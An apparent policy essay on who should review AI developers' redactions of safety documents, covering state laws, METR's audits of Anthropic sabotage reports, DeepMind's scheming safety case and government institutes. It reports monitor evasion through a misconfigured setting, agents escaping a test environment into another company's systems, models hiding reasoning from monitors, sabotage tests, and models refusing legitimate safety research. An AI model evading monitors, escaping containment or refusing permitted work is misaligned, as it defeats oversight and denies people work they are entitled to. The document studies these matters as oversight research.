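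- **Independence.** The framers of the US Constitution let Congress set its own pay because they feared that whoever paid its members would control them. A regulator who could publish a company's secrets might likewise use the threat to extract something else. The comparison only goes so far, because the public benefits from an independent legislature in a way that it doesn't obviously benefit from an independent software company.
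- **Energy.** Self-interested people sometimes do useful work that impartial people wouldn't bother to do. Developers largely choose which tests to run on their own models. A company that expects a reviewer to publish every embarrassing result may stop looking for embarrassing results.

The best argument in the developers' favour is probably that outside review could discourage them from testing, since a reviewer can't disclose the result of a test that nobody ran. This applies mainly to reviewers who would publish a lot. A company has much less reason to stop testing if the reviewer reads the results in private and objects only to unjustified secrecy.

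When people judge their own cases, Vermeule recommends what he calls substitute protections, which limit self-dealing without moving the decision elsewhere. At the Constitutional Convention, several delegates thought legislators could safely set their own pay because the public would see the figure and object if it was too high. James Madison accepted that each house of Congress should be able to expel its own members, but persuaded the delegates to require a two-thirds vote. These protections work because voters can look up a salary and count the votes for an expulsion. Readers can't check a redaction in the same way, so if developers are to judge their own withholding decisions, the protection can't depend on publicity.

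### The redaction clauses in state law

State legislators in the US have largely left the decision with developers and added duties to give reasons and keep records. The clearest example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which lets developers redact the documents they publish under the law when "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must say in the published version what kind of redactions it made and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

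The clause allows redactions to protect trade secrets on the same terms as redactions to protect public safety, so a developer may delete a fact about danger purely because a rival would find it useful. The developer decides, at least initially, which redactions are necessary. The clause gives nobody a right to see the unredacted text. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

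Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. To guard against leaks, the legislators exempted both from public records requests because the information could threaten public safety, and they required the office to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. If the state can keep those reports safe, there seems to be little reason not to trust it with an unredacted system card, unless the deleted details are much more dangerous than the reports.

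Legislators also cut two requirements from earlier drafts of the bill. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Drafts also called for a protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires large developers only to describe how they "approach" testing and to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. This second change may matter more than the redaction clause, because a developer that writes in general terms from the start has no redactions to justify.

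New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a stronger check. The public would have seen a redacted safety protocol, but the state's Attorney General could have read the full text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version moves the law closer to California's and has a new office in the Department of Financial Services receive developers' reports instead. It contains no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, according to MultiState. MLex (2026) reported in March that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the amendment, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

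*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act permits redaction on the same grounds as California's law. As in California, developers must justify their redactions and keep records. The article also notes that the new office can write rules. It is less clear whether the office will be able to read the unredacted text, and this may depend on those rules.

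| Law or bill | Who could see the unredacted text | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 as enacted | the redaction clause gives nobody access | none |
| New York, original RAISE Act | Attorney General and, according to Hattingh, the Division of Homeland Security | in early drafts only |
| New York, final RAISE Act | unclear; a new state office receives developers' reports | none |
| Illinois and Michigan, bills pending in September 2025 | Attorney General, on request | yearly, by an auditor the developer chooses |

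In SB 53's findings, California's legislature praised the principles in a report that the governor had requested. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues described their approach as "trust but verify" and recommended robust ways to check companies' safety claims independently, alongside rules that build on industry expertise. But California has so far trusted companies on redactions without adopting a way to verify them.

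### Hattingh's criticisms

Hattingh, a legal scholar who published his criticism in *Lawfare* two weeks before SB 53 became law, accepts that AI companies have valuable secrets that deserve protection. His first criticism is that even honest redactions can defeat the purpose of the documents. Trade secret law is so broad that it could protect even the fact that a company is pursuing some capability. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which rivals could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could delete the whole description and still comply fully, and readers would not know how it had tested its model.

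He would fix this by barring developers from citing trade secrecy alone to redact information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Developers could still redact the same information if publishing it endangered public safety. This is a good proposal because it would force developers to separate trade secrecy from public safety, which they often cite together. California did not adopt it, so his criticism applies in full to SB 53. The criticism also seems to apply to New York's final act, which keeps trade secrets as a separate ground for redaction.

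Hattingh's other criticism is that nobody tests the claims. It often becomes clear whether something is a trade secret only when parties argue the point in court. Until then, a company has a strong incentive to claim protection for anything that might qualify, including passages it wants to hide for other reasons. He would let the state contest redactions. In California nothing has changed on this point. New York's position may have become worse, because legislators removed the Attorney General's power to read the full text and substituted an office with uncertain powers. Hattingh also doubts that auditors picked by developers under the Illinois and Michigan bills would have much interest in judging redactions, but this concern doesn't apply in California or New York, which don't require audits.

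Hattingh also worries that the clauses will be hard to tighten later. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and courts count trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the promise ended. The ruling depended on whether the company had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it handed the data over. In 2002 an appeals court found such an expectation for cigarette ingredients without an explicit promise, because US law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. Hattingh fears that laws which never question a trade secret claim will lead AI companies to expect the same. The risk seems real but not decisive, since a state can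 offer companies a benefit in return for disclosure, or pay compensation.

SB 53 contains some other checks that Hattingh does not discuss. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about what they reasonably believe is a violation. An employee in such a role who knows what was redacted and thinks the stated justification is false can therefore report it with legal protection. But that employee has to recognise a violation and be willing to report their employer, and most doubtful redactions are not clear lies.

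### Developers' own rules

Developers have also written rules for themselves. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. In some circumstances, Anthropic must also appoint outside experts to review a report and give them an unredacted or minimally redacted copy. OpenAI promised less in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which does not cover who may read redacted text. It committed to publishing test results and information about safeguards, but reserved the right to redact or summarise them where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. It also committed to bringing in outside testers if it judged that a release warranted them and good ones were available. Under both policies, though, the company decides when to bring in outsiders and whom to choose.

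SB 53 gives such promises some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes outside review of its redactions into that framework, California's Attorney General can enforce that commitment. But the company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

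Giving reasons for redactions makes the conflict of interest more visible. Readers learn that a passage is missing and roughly what it was about, and they can notice if a company redacts far more than its rivals do. But when a developer cites both trade secrets and public safety, as OpenAI did when it withheld details of GPT-4, readers can't tell whether safety alone would have justified withholding the information. Developers could easily solve that problem by stating for each redaction whether they would have made it if they had no competitors, though readers would still have to trust the answer.

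Writing a justification may not reduce bias either. In the bargaining experiments, students became more realistic when they listed the weaknesses of their own case, whereas a developer writing a justification is expected to list the strengths of its case.

The threat of a later check could do more, even if checks were rare. In the earlier example, the developer gains 4 from secrecy and wrongly withholds 20% of items. Suppose a checker who makes no mistakes examines one redaction in ten, and the developer loses 20, in the same units, for each wrongful one found. The expected loss is 2, which halves both the developer's gain from secrecy and its wrongful withholding, to 10%. If the checker examines one in five, the expected loss cancels the gain, and wrongful withholding stops. With no checks, it stays at 20%, however large the penalty. Real companies wouldn't respond so neatly, especially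 if their bias is sincere. But the example suggests that developers could keep making the first decision, with the advantages of speed and knowledge, if someone else regularly examined a sample. California's five-year retention rule preserves the text that such a checker would need, but the state has not appointed anyone to read it.

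## The case for private auditors with access

California's law gives nobody the job of reading the full text, but a private auditor could do it. The auditor would read the text under a confidentiality agreement, judge each deletion and publish a verdict without revealing what was deleted. The developer would still make the first decision, but someone who gains nothing from the secrecy would then check it. This answers the complaint that outsiders can't test a developer's reasons, and the developer could learn of its mistakes.

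### How an auditor checks a secret

An audit of redactions has five steps:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on who may read the material, how they must protect it and what the auditor may say in public.
2. The developer hands over the full document, the version it plans to publish and its reason for each deletion.
3. The auditor compares the two versions, confirms that the developer has marked every deletion and asks whether each passage fits its stated reason.
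4. The auditor asks whether each passage is *material*, meaning that it would change a reader's or reviewer's conclusion. If so, the auditor can ask the developer to publish a summary in its place.
5. The developer checks the auditor's draft for confidential details, and the auditor publishes the verdict.

The paragraph deleted in the earlier example described how a developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. An auditor could report that the list of topics and the cut-off score would help an attacker, that the rest would mainly help a rival, and that none of it affects the system card's conclusion. This would show readers how much of the secrecy safety justifies, while telling attackers almost nothing. But readers would have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, so the report's reliability depends on the auditor's independence and access.

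### Forms of structured access

*Structured access* lets selected outsiders study a system or document under controls, without a public release. Evaluators have mostly worked through a model interface, sending prompts to the model over the internet and reading its answers. A developer can give them more access by switching off safety filters or showing the model's raw reasoning. Deeper access lets evaluators examine the model's internal workings or retrain it.

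An interface helps an auditor find out what a model can do, but it is little help in judging a deletion about training methods or an internal incident. That requires documents, which other industries have long shown to outsiders while keeping control of them. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a small team studies sensitive information in isolation from the people who could exploit it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in American patent lawsuits, the other side's experts read source code on the owner's secured computers at its lawyers' offices. The experts can't take copies away, and the owner logs every inspection.

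The deepest form is *embedded assessment*, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues date the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Even there, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure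 data.

| Form of access | What an auditor can check | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | whether the model can do what the developer says | training methods, incidents, the reasons for a redaction |
| Full documents | whether each deletion fits its stated reason | facts that the developer never wrote down in the document |
| On-site work | whether the documents match what the company does | systems and projects that the company doesn't show |

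### METR's review of the pilot sabotage report

METR went through most of the five steps in 2025 with the pilot version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report. In the report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the pilot with an internal review and METR's review, as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

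In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft and the proposed redactions, and it asked METR to comment on the redactions in public. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, the team applied four criteria:

- **Scope:** the general nature and extent of the deletions. METR found them relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research.
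- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the published reasons. Anthropic gave two, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the deleted material fell under them.
- **Balancing:** whether the deletions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. METR thought they did, because publishing the passages would have had a marginal or even negative effect on transparency or safety.
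- **Materiality:** whether any deletion bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest of the text was intact.

The materiality test led to a change in the published report. Anthropic had deleted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. This material mattered to METR's view that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks and that the report's conclusions also covered Opus 4.1. METR accepted the deletion but recommended summarizing what was removed. The published version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with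 better algorithms, along with some details about the two models. It did not include the figures.

METR admitted that it could not directly verify the compute estimate, so readers still relied on Anthropic's own calculation for the most important deletion. An auditor who reads a passage can say what is in it and whether it matters, but needs further access to data and systems to find out whether it is true.

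One argument against developers judging alone is that nobody corrects their mistakes. METR's questions exposed one such mistake. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real reasons out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor.

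One weakness of the balancing criterion is that it counts the developer's commercial interest. In the illustrative model used earlier, publication of any item is worth 10 to the public and secrecy is worth 4 to the developer. An auditor that gives the developer's gain half its weight will approve secrecy for every item with a public harm of 8 or more, which is 60% of items, compared with 50% for the impartial judge and 70% for the developer. A finding that a redaction is "justified on balance" is thus weaker than a finding that the public is better off without the passage. The difference probably mattered little in the pilot, since METR thought publication would have brought the public almost no benefit. It could matter a good deal where the public would benefit more, so an auditor should state how much weight it gives to the developer's commercial interest.

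### The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

METR applied the same criteria to Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published two versions of its review that March, because Anthropic had revised the report in response to a draft. The report had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason, which was protecting intellectual property in four cases and public safety in one.

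METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a reader with the full text can add to such footnotes:

- METR accepted the four intellectual property labels in general but noted that one of the passages contained no intellectual property. It was merely commercially sensitive.
- METR thought that the safety label was incomplete and should have read "public safety and operational security reasons".
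- METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would cost Anthropic something without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought that part of one passage could have been public at little cost.

METR overturned none of the redactions, found one broader than necessary and thought two of the labels inexact. The inexact labels could have legal consequences. SB 53 lets a developer redact its trade secrets but does not mention information that is only commercially sensitive. A passage with no intellectual property presumably contains no trade secret either, so a footnote that wrongly cites intellectual property could make a deletion look permitted when the law does not allow it. METR didn't discuss the statute, and whether a deletion is allowed would depend on the passage.

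Five redactions are a very small sample, and they probably make Anthropic look better than a typical sample would, since it knew that METR would read whatever it deleted. METR did not tell readers which redaction was too broad, and it had no power to make Anthropic publish the harmless part. Anthropic also had a say over METR's own text, which raises questions about editorial control and, more broadly, reviewers' independence. In this case METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how the new model's training differed from its predecessor's, and it said that none of its major conclusions depended on the change.

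METR later gave a much briefer assurance about several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. This assurance covers only materiality, so it would still hold if a company had withheld something that the public ought to know but that had no bearing on the question METR was studying.

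### What the developer never wrote down

METR's verdict on the Opus 4.6 report did not cover everything that Anthropic withheld. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private correspondence and left some of the answers out of the report. METR stated that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to include or exclude each answer.

Auditing only redactions leaves a serious gap, because omissions leave no visible trace. A developer that expects an auditor to judge its redactions can avoid that judgement by leaving awkward information out of the document. Such audits may even encourage developers to write vaguer documents.

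Some of what Anthropic left out had affected METR's opinion. METR dropped two of its objections and downgraded another from significant to minor because of what it learned in private. The downgraded objection concerned a scan of Anthropic's training tasks for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. METR became less worried after Anthropic told it that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR included these details in its review.

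Anthropic also told METR about faults in an experiment that tested how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse at the task than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in other experiments. Knowing that a published result was unreliable seems unlikely to help an attacker, so an impartial judge would probably have wanted Anthropic's report to disclose the problem. The public knows about the faults only because METR chose to mention them and Anthropic didn't object.

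A document with no redactions can also give readers inadequate evidence for its conclusions. In May 2026 METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and notes that Anthropic asked for no specific redactions. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed but thought the evidence in the section was inadequate to establish this. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the section alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

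An auditor who judged only the deletions would have found nothing wrong with that section. Auditors of any safety document therefore need to check both whether the developer's deletions were justified and whether what remains is enough to support the conclusion.

### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case without access

External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case ran into the problem of omissions with almost no inside help. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In this one, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and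 had a chance to comment on their draft near the end.

Barrett and colleagues found a weak premise in DeepMind's reasoning from the published text alone. DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops human employees from doing so. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in response. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes. In both cases, people with access to a sensitive system caused the harm without stealth because the usual controls failed.

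The paper also did not describe which tools and safeguards counted as part of the system, which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it, or how anyone would oversee them, and it lacked the hazard analysis that engineers in other safety-critical industries normally prepare. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had done this work and kept it private or had never done it. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released the model. They spent part of their time reconstructing missing analysis, and say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the rest.

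Their remedy is controlled disclosure. A developer that has to restrict some of its evidence should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. Readers would then know that something had been left out, as they do when a redaction is marked. This would also have narrowed METR's gap, because Anthropic would have had to list the private facts its case depended on.

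Barrett and colleagues worry that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. Reviewers with private access can reduce this risk by raising their objections with the developer first, as METR did, so that some of them lead to corrections instead of public criticism.

### A proposal for routine audits

These reviews were one-off, and each began with a developer's decision to publish or to invite someone in. Brundage and colleagues want to make audits routine. Their auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with regulations, good industry practice and the company's own policies. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version.

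One proposal sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much the auditor takes on trust. It gives loose cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months; model interface and a little private information about one system | $300,000 to $600,000 | any deliberate concealment |
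| 2, moderate | months; unredacted safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | several years; any system, process or decision | several million dollars a year | very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | several million dollars a year | entirely new methods of evasion |

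Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the first was already achievable and the second would become achievable by mid-year. The upper two levels still need research.

METR's reviews of the sabotage reports seem to fall between the lower two levels. METR read unredacted documents, as a second-level auditor would, but it depended heavily on Anthropic's answers. In the pilot, it wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's official answers, but it managed to interview only one. An auditor with this much access can judge marked redactions, but discovering what a company has left out altogether mostly requires the third level, which nobody has yet reached.

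For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to detect omissions. Auditors could account for how the company used its computing power, which might reveal a model it never mentioned. They could draw random samples of its logs and compare its private documents with its public ones. Employees could report withheld information through protected channels, perhaps for a reward. Comparing documents seems the most practical method for checking withholding decisions, because it needs no new technology. If an internal risk assessment lists six concerns and the public version lists four, the auditor can ask about the other two.

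Their rule for refusals is also useful. When a company denies access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when they qualify an opinion for lack of evidence. If the rule were applied to redactions, an auditor who could not read a passage would report its redaction as unsupported. A developer would then have to decide whether secrecy from the auditor was worth a bad verdict, and could no longer prevail just by withholding the evidence.

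A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle to routine audits than money. A second-level audit at $1 million would cost 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as large under SB 53. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations will have to take staff off other work, such as testing models before release, to do audits. To keep auditors from depending on their clients, Brundage and colleagues want safeguards that include a non-profit body to set standards for auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

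Speed is not much of an obstacle either. METR was still reviewing the Opus 4.6 report weeks after the model's release, so the review did not delay it. But the review came too late to inform that release, and METR acknowledged that the lack of major incidents in those weeks had made it more confident in its conclusion.

### Leaks and how to limit them

Each additional person with access could leak information, and working on site reduces this risk in some ways and increases it in others. Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain that remote access often exposes passwords or other credentials to the internet, where an attacker who gets into the evaluator's network could use them to steal a model or remove its safety controls. Evaluators avoid this by working on the company's machines in its offices. But they also come across more confidential information, some of it by accident. They may overhear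 a conversation about an unrelated project, or an employee may tell them informally about a concern that never reached management.

The safeguards they recommend come largely from banking, nuclear power and defence:

- **Supervision:** the developer gives evaluators only the access that comparable employees have, logs what they do and keeps them physically apart from unrelated work. It can withdraw access quickly if something goes wrong.
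- **Vetting:** the developer checks evaluators' backgrounds before they start.
- **Limits on what leaves the site:** evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and work on company laptops. The developer screens material before it goes out, and lawyers can review the evaluators' notes or a third party can hold them.
- **Cooling-off periods:** evaluators wait before they take a job with one of the developer's competitors. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

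On the last of these, Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that a developer's own engineers may be able to move straight to a rival with everything they know, so an evaluator under a strict cooling-off period could in some respects be the safer person to tell. This argument doesn't help with the most dangerous material, such as the details of a biology test, where the fear is misuse rather than competition. A developer can reasonably insist that only one or two specialists see that material.

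Safeguards can also hinder auditors. Escorts and background checks slow the work, and a developer that controls an evaluator's notes has some control over the findings. The most sensible compromise is probably to give auditors broad access on site but strictly limit what they can take away. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that a ban on removing copies could make developers comfortable with fairly broad access. An auditor of redactions could easily work this way, because reporting a verdict requires taking very little of the text off site.

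Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite no case of an AI evaluator leaking a developer's secrets, but the field is so young that a clean record would not prove much. Their nearest example is a federal judge's order that Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A court could also demand an AI auditor's files. This could deter honest developers from inviting auditors, while a developer that invites nobody creates no such files. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that voluntary audits could punish the well-intentioned in this way. Requiring every large developer to have an audit would largely remove the unfairness.

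### Audits that the law requires

Most audits of frontier developers are still voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report but had not, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Google DeepMind promises outside evaluation only "as appropriate", according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, so it keeps much the same discretion as Anthropic and OpenAI.

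Illinois goes further than California or New York. Charnock, Williams and colleagues count its SB 315 (2026) among the regulatory requirements for outside evaluation. The act requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the section that sets out their duties. Developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

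The sentence that creates the audit duty concerns compliance and does not mention redactions. An auditor can hardly certify that a company has described its safety practices accurately without reading what it deleted, so the duty may bring some redactions under review indirectly. But a company can comply with a disclosure law while withholding more than an impartial judge would. To catch over-withholding, the law would have to require the auditor to apply something like METR's balancing and materiality tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but this requirement barely addresses what signatories may leave out of their documents.

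In 2025, the Californian bill AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. An early version of another Californian bill that year, SB 813, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Registration would make it easier to identify auditors and remove bad ones. Designation would also mean that an auditor's authority came from the state, whereas METR judged Anthropic's redactions because Anthropic asked it to.

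## The case for government institutes and regulators

Unlike METR, a government does not need a developer's invitation. If legislators give it the power, it can send in a reviewer whom the company did not choose and fine a company that refuses to hand over a document. It can also answer Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", by pointing to a statute. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test frontier models, but neither can make a developer cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem only slightly when it says that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select.

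A public body has no AI model to sell, and its officials can hold security clearances. Whether a description of a monitoring system would help attackers depends partly on what they already know, which intelligence agencies work hard to find out. In the illustrative model used earlier, a reviewer whose estimates of harm can be off by up to 6 decides 15% of items wrongly. If better knowledge of threats cut the maximum error to 3, the share would fall to 7.5%. Officials could correct a company in both directions, because they might know that a passage it wants to delete has circulated among hackers for months, or that a passage it plans to publish would help a hostile state more than the company's staff realise.

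The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, usually before their release. Developers take part voluntarily. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament whether the institute would get statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written after the events of June 2026, notes that the institute still has no direct regulatory powers, though it appears to have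 more influence within government than its American counterpart.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is an example of what the institute can tell the public. It reports tests of whether four models would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and the computer system. The assistant had chances to sabotage its work, for instance by deliberately doing it badly. To make the setting realistic, the institute's researchers imitated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, by intercepting the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers.

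Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research that the models described as inappropriate or concerning. When the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues warned that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. They also disclosed that they could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, so readers can see that the evidence on GPT-5 is weaker.

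The report names the models and includes some awkward findings, which is more than a company's summary might do. But it covers how models behave, not whether their developers redacted too much from their documents. To judge that, the institute would need the unredacted documents and permission to comment on them, as METR had.

Outsiders also can't tell how many results the institute keeps to itself. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to say which models it had received before release, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". He said the institute aimed to publish results where possible, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear who signs off a report or how far a developer can object to it. Commercial sensitivity therefore influences publication even when the reviewer has no product to sell.

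Some of the institute's findings appear only as general trends. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the institute's first trends report, estimates that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can do without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. Figures like this warn the public without exposing a particular company, but no one can use them to check that company's redactions.

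The institute can be more specific when ministers want the public to act. In the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), ministers used its tests to warn business leaders about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, a week after Anthropic announced it. Sceptics had called Anthropic's warnings advertising, but this judgement came from people who had access to the model and did not profit from its sale.

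### The US center

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, under an order that officials use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts it at a little over a sixth.

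The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. The government's access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure conditions. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It provides for officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention the public.

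The center published its assessments of models until that month, when administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while they carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Associated Press story reports that publication had still not resumed in early November, and that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers don't seem to have wanted this. OpenAI, for one, had urged the administration to preserve the center's power.

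The center still publishes methods and guidance. In October it issued voluntary practices, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for handling incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the center was seeking public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its users. But its assessments of particular models have stopped, and outsiders would need those to check a developer's account of its own system.

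Compulsory evaluation alone would not fix this. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require every frontier model to undergo evaluation by the center (formerly abbreviated CAISI) before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The rule's effect would therefore be limited by the center's capacity to keep up with releases.

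### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Its main advantage is that developers have legal duties towards it. The Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, and to report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

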